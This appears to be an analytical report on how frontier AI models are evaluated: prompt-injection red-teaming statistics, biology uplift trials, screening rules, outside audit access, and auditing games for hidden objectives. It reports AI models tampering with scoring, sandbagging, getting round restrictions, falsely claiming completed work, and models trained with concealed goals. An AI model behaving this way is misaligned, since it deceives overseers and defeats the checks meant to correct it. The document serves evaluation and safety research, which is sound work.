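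Improving an automated attacker can have a similar effect. The standard version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks. Gray Swan and Anthropic then trained a stronger version against older Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, it successfully attacked Opus 4.8 running without safeguards in 57.5% of 40 coding scenarios. It had trained on the same 40 scenarios, so it might do worse on new ones. Even so, finding no attacks with a standard tool is poor evidence that a model is safe.

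Anthropic also held its first live bug bounty for prompt injection, in which expert red-teamers spent a week competing for prizes. The 12 scenarios included four each for tool use, coding and browsing. The organisers hid the models' identities and accepted at most one successful attack per person on each scenario and model.

In the bounty, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 but more robust than Sonnet 4.6. An automated benchmark of stored attacks gave the same order, as did Shade on both coding and computer use with safeguards on. Evaluators who only want to know whether a new model is more robust than the last one may therefore lose little by automating the test. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 against the professional red-teamers' browser attacks, but the red-teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably made Opus 4.7 look less robust.

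### One attempt and two hundred

An automated attacker can easily keep trying, and the results depend heavily on how long it continues. The table gives Anthropic's figures for Shade with safeguards on and the models reasoning before they act. In the computer-use test, a model operates a computer through its screen, as a person would.

| Model | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 1 attempt | Computer use, 200 attempts |
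|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | 37.5% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.43% | 25.0% | 0.61% | 14.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.99% | 80.0% | 6.21% | 64.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 0% | 0% | 0.32% | 21.4% |

In computer-use tests, a single attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded about one time in 20, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in more than half of the test cases. Opus 4.7 resisted attacks much better on both measures.

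Evaluators can't calculate the 200-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate, because successes cluster in the cases where a model is weak. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a single-attempt rate of 5.11% would make at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain, and a rate of 0.61% would produce at least one 71% of the time. The measured 200-attempt rates are much lower. With 14 test cases and 200 attempts at each, the single-attempt rates are consistent with 143 successes for Opus 4.8, spread over eight cases, and 17 for Opus 4.7, spread over two.

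Single attempts can also give the wrong impression of how models compare. On coding tasks, Sonnet 4.6 looks only slightly more vulnerable than Opus 4.8 after one attempt, but it is more than twice as vulnerable after 200. Without safeguards, a single attack on coding tasks succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8, three times the 2.34% rate against Opus 4.7. After 200 attempts, the rates were similar, at 57.5% for Opus 4.8 and 60.0% for Opus 4.7.

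The same problem affects tests of safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attack attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer-use tests, but made no statistically significant difference to an attacker with 200 attempts. That attacker's success rate rose from 50% to 57.1% because of one test case in which a single attempt out of 200 succeeded.

With 14 cases, one lucky attempt can move the result by seven percentage points. If Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 were equally robust, a gap as large as the one between them, eight cases against two, would still arise by chance about one time in 20. To measure robustness against a persistent attacker, evaluators therefore need many attempts per case and many more than 14 cases.

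### Exam questions and trials with novices

In biology, the cheapest test is a set of expert questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the leading model scored 43.8%. Anthropic has since recorded 47% for Opus 4.8 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. These scores suggest that a chatbot can now give a novice better advice than an expert could, but the novice still has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the work.

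Two studies from February 2026 tested how far novices get with AI help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems to be solved on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Both studies used leading models from around mid-2025 and compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet.

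| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Measure | Correct answers | Completion of three core laboratory tasks |
| Result without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on the computer tasks, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Six of the eight sets of tasks were written or multiple-choice, and only ten of the 57 participants did them.

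The study also tested the models alone, and the results show that a model's own score can overstate or understate what people achieve with its help. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, but novices using them scored only 25%. On a test about human pathogens, both scored about 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 28%, ahead of the best model's 21%.

In the laboratory, AI made no significant difference to the trial's main outcome, which was completing the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, as did five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of people with AI and 19% of those without it to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out a meaningful effect.

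Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is below the 3.5-fold improvement on the computer tasks. Since the two studies used models of the same generation, the exam-style tests probably overstated the practical help these models could give novices.

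### Why the laboratory trial found so little

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques performed. Heavy AI users also did no better at growing cells than light users.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, found another explanation in the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* looks at a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but only 12 succeeded at the whole task, so practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

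The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones, often after the model had given them bad advice. Only 29 of the 56 people had used both the right fragments and a suitable method. The 12 successes amount to 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have managed the practical work with better advice.

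They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The trial fairly measured what people achieved with models from 2025, but its result may well understate what people could achieve now.

Jia, Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* goes further, arguing that lack of laboratory experience offers little protection. It estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, although expert judgement takes years. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. But very few people in either group completed the full sequence, so learning individual techniques was not enough.

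### Smaller trials

Developers often run much smaller trials than these. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory study of ten people, five in each group, that was too small to show whether an apparent advantage for the AI group was real. It also lists a controlled trial by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and the weaker Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials covered the acquisition of biological weapons and contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

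The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another scaled-down trial. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, using either a pre-release version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Each participant in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had up to 156 hours. The Beam trial's scoring was fairly careful, since two outside experts in influenza research helped design it and took account of whether the steps would work in sequence.

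The results were not statistically significant, and a trial this small could easily miss a large difference. The trial also addresses a narrower question than most uplift trials because it compares Beam with another model. It can estimate how much danger the release would add, but not how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. A small trial like this can still show where people get stuck and which bad advice they follow, but it can't establish that a model is safe.

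### Human work that evaluators can sample

No developer could repeat the laboratory trial for every release. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total, and the trial also required staff and a laboratory. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials in biology for Opus 4.8. But evaluators can keep part of the human work with much less time and money.

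A competition is a fairly cheap way to recruit many attackers. Nasr and colleagues paid $14,600 in prizes to the seven highest-ranked participants, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. More than 500 people took part, so most received nothing. These figures exclude the cost of running the competition. A less interesting target might also attract fewer skilled people.

Evaluators can then replay the successful attacks against later models automatically. Gray Swan's benchmark does this with attacks from thousands of red-teamers, chosen because they worked against several models. But these collections go out of date. Even with 100 attempts per scenario, the stored attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in only 9.6% of cases, and Anthropic says it no longer learns much about leading models from the benchmark. This was one of its reasons for holding the bug bounty. A sensible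 compromise is to automate the routine tests and bring in people whenever the success rate approaches zero.

Experts can also sample what automated tests produce. Anthropic reports that experts spent over a hundred hours on its whole alignment assessment of Opus 4.8, and inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts in that time. Reading every session of the automated audit would have taken far longer.

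Reusing old data may be the best way to economize on uplift trials. Rodriguez and colleagues learned a lot from the records of a trial that had ended more than a year earlier. A developer could give a new model the questions that novices asked in such a trial and have experts check the answers. This would show whether the model still gives the bad advice that held people back in 2025, but not what a novice would ask next after getting a better answer, or whether they would follow it. To find that out, the developer could have a few dozen new volunteers use the model for only the planning steps, which don't require a laboratory.

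## Full tests only for models that a quick check flags

Developers can't give every release the full set of human tests, so they have to choose which models get them. One way is two-stage testing, in which every new model gets a quick check, usually automated, and only the models it flags get the full tests.

### How much two stages catch

Two-stage testing catches a dangerous model only if both stages do, so its overall sensitivity is

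sensitivity of the screen × share of flagged dangerous models that the full protocol catches

If the screen catches 90% of dangerous models and the full protocol catches 90% of those, the two stages together catch 81%. Running the full protocol on every model would catch 90%, so the screen lowers detection by nine percentage points.

This assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If both miss the same 10% of dangerous models, the combination catches 90%, as many as running the full protocol on every model. If each misses a different 10%, with no overlap, the combination catches 80%. Shared errors make repeated light checks less useful, but here they mean that screening causes fewer additional misses, because the full protocol would have missed the same models anyway.

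False alarms in the screen do less harm, because the full protocol can still clear a harmless model, so evaluators can deliberately make the screen oversensitive. The table reuses the invented example of 200 models, 20 of them dangerous. A full test again costs ten times as much as a light one and catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines, and errors are independent.

| Screen's sensitivity | Screen's specificity | Full tests needed | Dangerous models caught | Total cost (in light tests) |
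|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 36 | 16.2 | 560 |
| 95% | 80% | 55 | 17.1 | 750 |
| 99% | 60% | 92 | 17.8 | 1,118 |
| No screen | – | 200 | 18.0 | 2,000 |

The most sensitive screen recovers nearly all of the lost detection with a little over half the effort of fully testing every model. The extra effort needed to find each additional dangerous model rises at each step: it is equivalent to about 21 full tests when moving from the first screen to the second, about 51 from the second to the third, and about 490 when dropping the screen altogether.

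A lower pass mark helps only if dangerous models score at least somewhat higher than harmless ones. If a dangerous model sandbags on the screen, or the screen leaves out its one dangerous skill, its score will look like that of a harmless model.

### Rules that allow reduced testing

Anthropic used to have an explicit two-stage rule, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A preliminary assessment determined whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its automated test results showed a gain equivalent to at least four times as much effective computing power, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Otherwise it needed no further testing.

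Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, uses a similar phrase for a different purpose. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a new model when it releases one that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly" or list the tests such a model must take. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

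The reference point has also changed. The old rule measured progress since the last comprehensive assessment. The new one compares a model with any model that has a published risk analysis, which may be in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each major release. Several small improvements could therefore add up to a large one without triggering the rule.

Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, are a partial backstop. They cover all its publicly deployed models, though Anthropic may analyse similar ones together. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a single section on misalignment risks for all models except Mythos 5 and a model labelled "Model 2".

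In a July system card, Anthropic wrote that it may skip high-effort work, such as uplift trials with human participants, for models that don't push the capability frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

OpenAI calls its two stages "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Periodic deep dives are useful even when the automated tests flag nothing, because tests that have stopped working flag fewer models, and the failure could otherwise go unnoticed.

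The European Commission's code has lighter duties, such as an exemption from independent evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the assessed model on any relevant lightweight benchmark. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. This test is stricter than comparing overall ability, because a single large gain on a relevant benchmark can disqualify a model.

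### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, soon after assessing the stronger Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8's chemical and biological capabilities did not exceed Mythos Preview's, so it gave the new model only automated tests in this area.

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. Anthropic can't rule out that its recent models cross this threshold, so it applies the corresponding safeguards by default. The second covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, and only this threshold remained in question.

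The screen consisted of five biological evaluations, for which Anthropic published 21 scores comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored lower on 16, the same on three and higher on two. On nine more general life-science tests, it did worse on seven, tied on one and did better on one.

A screen with fixed thresholds would have flagged Opus 4.8. The model exceeded at least one of Anthropic's thresholds for "notable capability" in four of the five evaluations. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, was more than twice the experts' average. Opus 4.8 was not put through the full protocol because of how it compared with Mythos Preview.

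Anthropic then repeated its verdict on Mythos Preview: the model would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop novel weapons, but Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. Tests with experts could have reduced that uncertainty.

The inference was less direct for chemical weapons. Anthropic's red-teamers had tested Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8's chemical risk no greater because it was not more capable overall than Mythos Preview on the biological tests or on an organic chemistry test. Neither kind of test measures how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

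Anthropic also carried over its verdict on automated AI research without surveying its staff again, but in this case it had additional evidence about the new model. From about 5,600 internal sessions, it collected examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of a competent researcher, such as claiming to monitor code changes when it wasn't.

### Seven pathogens against none

One of the two higher scores came from a test of evading DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. The test measures whether a model can design fragments that would get past these checks and still assemble as intended. A script counted Opus 4.8 as successful for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none.

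Anthropic attributed the gap mainly to the script, which it believes wrongly penalised a reasonable approach Mythos Preview took. It also said it does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The test concerns known weapons, for which safeguards were already in place, so Anthropic worked on better tests for novel weapons instead of repairing this one.

The detailed scores are consistent with that explanation. Mythos Preview matched or beat Opus 4.8 on four of the script's five criteria but scored 0.088 on the fifth, where Opus 4.8 scored 0.457. An error in grading that criterion could have made otherwise good designs fail. But a real weakness in one part of the task would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic did not publish a corrected score. Experts could have settled the question by regrading Mythos Preview's designs, with far less work than a new red-teaming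 exercise.

A faulty script is also a reason to distrust low scores from later models. Anthropic reused the test for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July, changing only what compatibility required. Sonnet 5 succeeded for five pathogens and Opus 5 for seven. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not confident that detailed differences between models' scores would translate into real-world differences.

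The other test on which Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview has models study measurements of some RNA sequences and then predict how well others will perform. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.786 for Opus 4.8 and 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that a real project would make only the most promising sequences, so it added a score for the top 5%. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, no better than random guessing, and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

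This is a sensible measure, but Anthropic seems to have added it after seeing that Opus 4.8 was ahead on the original one. Evaluators who can choose a measure after seeing the results are more likely to find one that supports the conclusion they expected. In Anthropic's favour, the company also introduced a median design score and kept reporting it in July, when Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on that score.

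The script is only part of Anthropic's case for discounting the DNA result. The company would also have applied the same safeguards even if Opus 4.8 really was better at this task. The result could still matter for estimating the remaining risk, since safeguards can fail and a more capable model would then do more damage.

### The published criticism

In the review *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi disliked the decision to skip manual testing, mainly because developers should keep up good habits and stay in practice. But thezvi accepted the reasoning for it, because there was so much evidence that Opus 4.8 added little risk beyond Mythos Preview.

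A more general concern in the review is double counting. A developer might hold back a powerful model as too dangerous, then use it as the reference for releasing a slightly weaker model without extra precautions. The second model would pass because it is no worse than the first, although nobody had shown the first to be safe for release. thezvi doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was its hacking ability.

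Anthropic had also changed the threshold for novel weapons two days before the system card came out. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new one covers models that can replace world-leading specialists throughout the design and deployment of a weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification of what it had always meant, but called it a revision on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). thezvi called the new threshold strictly harder to cross and argued that a well-funded team might succeed with less eminent virologists.

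If the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, the change does not undermine the inherited verdict, because Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the old, easier one. The change matters more for future models, because finding that one has not crossed the threshold will now be less reassuring.

### When weaker overall means weaker at everything

If all of a model's skills rose and fell with one general ability, a model that was weaker overall would also be weaker at every dangerous task. Real models have individual strengths. Suppose that the difference between two models on any one skill varies around their overall gap, following a bell curve, and that these variations are independent. The chance that the weaker model is better at something dangerous then depends on how large the gap is compared with the typical variation (its standard deviation):

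| Overall gap, in standard deviations | Weaker model is better at one given skill | Weaker model is better at one or more of ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.3% |

Evaluators should expect the weaker model to be ahead in some area if the gap between the models is small, but can reasonably assume it isn't ahead in any if the gap is very large.

Some of Anthropic's models have uneven skills. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, but according to thezvi, a version without safety training was better at running an influence campaign. Opus 4.8 also did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on the RNA design task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have almost the same score on Anthropic's index of general capability (162.1 and 161.3), but in a test of attacks on browser software, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132.

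Testing the dangerous skills directly avoids most of this problem. Anthropic did so for several biological skills, which makes its conclusion about Opus 4.8's biological risks more convincing than its conclusion about the chemical ones. But automated tests can't measure how much people gain from a model. For example, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 markedly more honest when working as an agent. If that also made its advice more reliable, a novice might get more help from it than from a model with slightly higher test scores.

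A rule that any higher score triggers the full protocol would be too sensitive for most developers. If a weaker model has a 10% chance of beating the reference by luck on each of ten independent tests, it has a 65% chance of doing so on at least one. Evaluators could first repeat the tests on which the new model scored higher and have an expert check the grading. They would then need human tests only if the lead remained and involved a skill that mattered to the risk assessment.

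### Sonnet 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic used the same approach for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Neither model had expert red-teaming or uplift trials for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic did make the automated screen more sensitive by testing several versions of each model, including one without safeguards, and reporting the highest score on each evaluation.

Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and reused Opus 4.8's verdict on novel weapons, which it had already reused from Mythos Preview. Reusing verdicts this way can miss a gradual rise in capability, because each model may be slightly more capable than the last and still count as comparable. This probably did no harm here, since Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on most of the biological tests. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full protocol.

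Opus 5 was a harder case because the screen no longer showed that the new model was weaker than its reference, Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some. For example, it scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 56% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment to argue that Opus 5 was still less capable overall in this area. Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 each had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. The early Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. In one, it abandoned part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours.

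Three runs are weak evidence. If the two models were equally reliable and only one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. The evidence is somewhat stronger because Opus 5 got stuck the same way in both of its runs, repeatedly checking its work instead of producing designs. But better instructions might fix that, and an attacker would have good reason to try them. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale.

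Anthropic also warns that automated tests may not reflect how models perform in real research. It gave this as a reason why Opus 5's high scores might exaggerate its usefulness, but the same limitation could make a quick check underestimate a model. The case for human testing was therefore stronger for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8.

### Testing fully before the threshold

The best defence of this practice is that weak tests are good enough for a model far below a threshold, as long as the developer runs the full protocol before any model could cross it. The developer can then skip the full protocol as long as

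gain since the last full test + possible error in measuring that gain < distance from the last fully tested model to the threshold

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the last fully tested model was 30 points below the threshold and the screen could underestimate progress by up to 10 points. The developer would have to run the full protocol before the screen showed a gain of 20 points. Until then, even a crude screen would be adequate.

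This approach also gives evaluators enough time to do the full tests well. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after its predecessor, Sonnet 5 about five weeks after that, and Opus 5 less than four weeks later. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would not have fit any of those gaps. In 2024, after completing a set of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

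It is hard to know how far a model is from the threshold. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict how much room remained before a model became dangerous, so it had relied on rough predictions. It still does not quantify how far Mythos Preview is from the threshold for novel weapons. Its case rests on qualitative limitations, such as the model's weakness in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement, and on preliminary results from newer tests.

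A screen can also stop working as models improve. Anthropic used to run a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in automated AI research, because a model that failed them probably lacked the necessary skills. Opus 5 exceeded the highest human performance thresholds on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for dangerous ability. A screen like this now flags nearly every new model, including harmless ones, so a developer who still used it would have to run the full protocol almost every time or build a harder screen.

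## Outside audits with less time and less access

Anthropic decided for itself which of its models needed the full protocol. An outside auditor could check such a decision, but only with the time and access the developer grants. An audit may therefore follow a light protocol even if the auditor wanted to run the full one.

### What an auditor needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that developers can limit: auditors' access to the model, their information about it, and their time. With black-box access, auditors send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model and see some internal signals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. White-box access lets them see and change the model's internal activations.

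The table follows that division, with some additions.

| What the auditor lacks | What becomes hard or impossible to find out |
|---|---|
| Time | Whether a failed task would succeed with a repaired scaffold or a new test |
| Enough queries | How often rare behaviour occurs, and what the model can do in very long runs |
| A version without refusals | Whether the model can't do something dangerous or only declines to |
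| Visible reasoning | Whether the model held back on purpose or suspected a test |
| Weights, or an interface for fine-tuning and reading activations | Whether training would bring out a hidden ability |
| Training data | Where a strange behaviour came from, and which others to look for |
| Internal incident records | What the model has already done in real work at the company |

Auditors need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that tests with the safeguards in place can't show how much harm someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights, and that tests without them can't show whether they work. At the time, outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards in place.

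Some developers have since given outside testers more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave both versions of GPT-5 to testers working on biology and hacking. The company also let several organisations read the model's reasoning, because some sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there.

Query limits can use up much of a short audit. Ten attempts at AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens each, use a billion tokens. Suppose the developer's interface handles a million tokens a minute. One tester could finish in about 17 hours, but five testers each making ten attempts and sharing the interface equally would need about three and a half days, half of a one-week audit.

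Deeper access can make up for some lost time. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 30,000 samples to be fairly sure of seeing an answer the model gives once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who can read token probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer almost at once, as Jones and colleagues did for their forecasts, though not for long agent sessions. Extra documents help less in a short audit because auditors have little time to read them.

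### Reports of shorter windows

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as relayed in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the claim to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

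OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* describes a similar report from 2024 that the company had fitted its safety tests for GPT-4 Omni into one week. A member of the team responsible said the tests had been done but conceded that the schedule was compressed.

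METR's comments on OpenAI's o3 are more useful because METR made them under its own name. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation would probably raise the scores. OpenAI (2025) says in the model's system card that METR's work lasted 15 days. METR had access to earlier checkpoints and some of OpenAI's internal results.

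Fifteen days was enough for METR to catch attempts to cheat in about 1% of all task attempts. On one programming task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. METR saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in o3's outputs, but warned that it wouldn't necessarily show up there.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has allowed short testing windows. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European Commission's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

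By July 2026, some testers told Axios, they had days for testing instead of the weeks they used to have. Researchers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. The article doesn't include any developer's reply about testing time.

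These reports are good evidence of pressure. They come from several sources over two years, and METR's account of its own work is on the record. But most of the testers are anonymous, and they have an obvious interest in getting more time. OpenAI's point about efficiency is partly right, because machines can now run in hours some tests that used to take people days. The argument is weaker for elicitation, where people have to find out why a model failed and try something else. The length of a testing window also doesn't show whether the testers missed anything.

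### What short tests have missed

In the Financial Times account, according to TechBriefly, GPT-4's concerning capabilities came to light only after two months of testing. If so, a test lasting a few days would have missed them, unless later testers could work much faster because they already knew what to look for. This is one recollection about a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence.

The best-documented case of an assessment missing a problem comes from a developer's own testing. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model as an agent on internal systems. A team ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel, including an automated audit, checks for sandbagging, attempts to get the model to steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real coding requests. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going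 ahead.

The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic gives several reasons why the 24-hour test missed them:

- The automated auditor had trouble faking very long sessions, where Anthropic was most worried about the model's behaviour.
- Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a large number of transcripts.
- Only a small group could use the model during the test, which limited the variety of situations.
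- The deadline encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

Only the last of these is purely about time. Another day with the same auditor and the same few people would have helped with the number of transcripts, but not much with the length or variety of the sessions. Some of the behaviours found later were also rare. Attempts to get round restrictions, for example, appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs in internal use.

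The check did catch early signs of other problems, such as the model claiming to have completed steps it had made up. Anthropic considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it. But an outside auditor with a week and no internal incident records is in much the same position as this team, and knows less about the model.

Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of giving similar teams the same flawed model, some for one week and others for four. Experiments that vary how much access teams have to the model are more common.

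### Searching for a planted flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested auditors on a model they had trained to exploit the system that scored it in training, and to keep that goal secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them identified it.

Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributes. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. AI auditors can start each game without knowing the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same model to an agent with chat, training-data and interpretability tools (which help auditors read a model's internal activations).

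A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would achieve about the same rate if someone could always recognise the right answer among them, so the extra runs probably repeated many of the same mistakes. The interpretability tools and the search through the training data were key to winning the game, so an auditor without that access would probably have done worse. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score.

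Another of Anthropic's agents needed less access. It held hundreds of conversations with each target in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. But a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so it saved less expert time than one might expect from that result.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of targets, with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing the model, and then gave each model milder or stronger training not to confess.

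The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could write 25,000 tokens per audit, then named up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri | 30.9% |
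| Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools don't require the model's weights, but the auditor must be able to put text where normally only the model or the system writes, which a chat window doesn't allow. A developer could allow this through its interface without exposing much, and refusing would considerably limit an auditor like this one.

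The results in those three rows also depended on a helper model, which wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the auditor used the same tools by itself, it found the behaviour in only about 35% of audits, no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue plain text, the auditor never tried.

Tools that read or change a model's internals helped on some targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering for honesty was especially misleading because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

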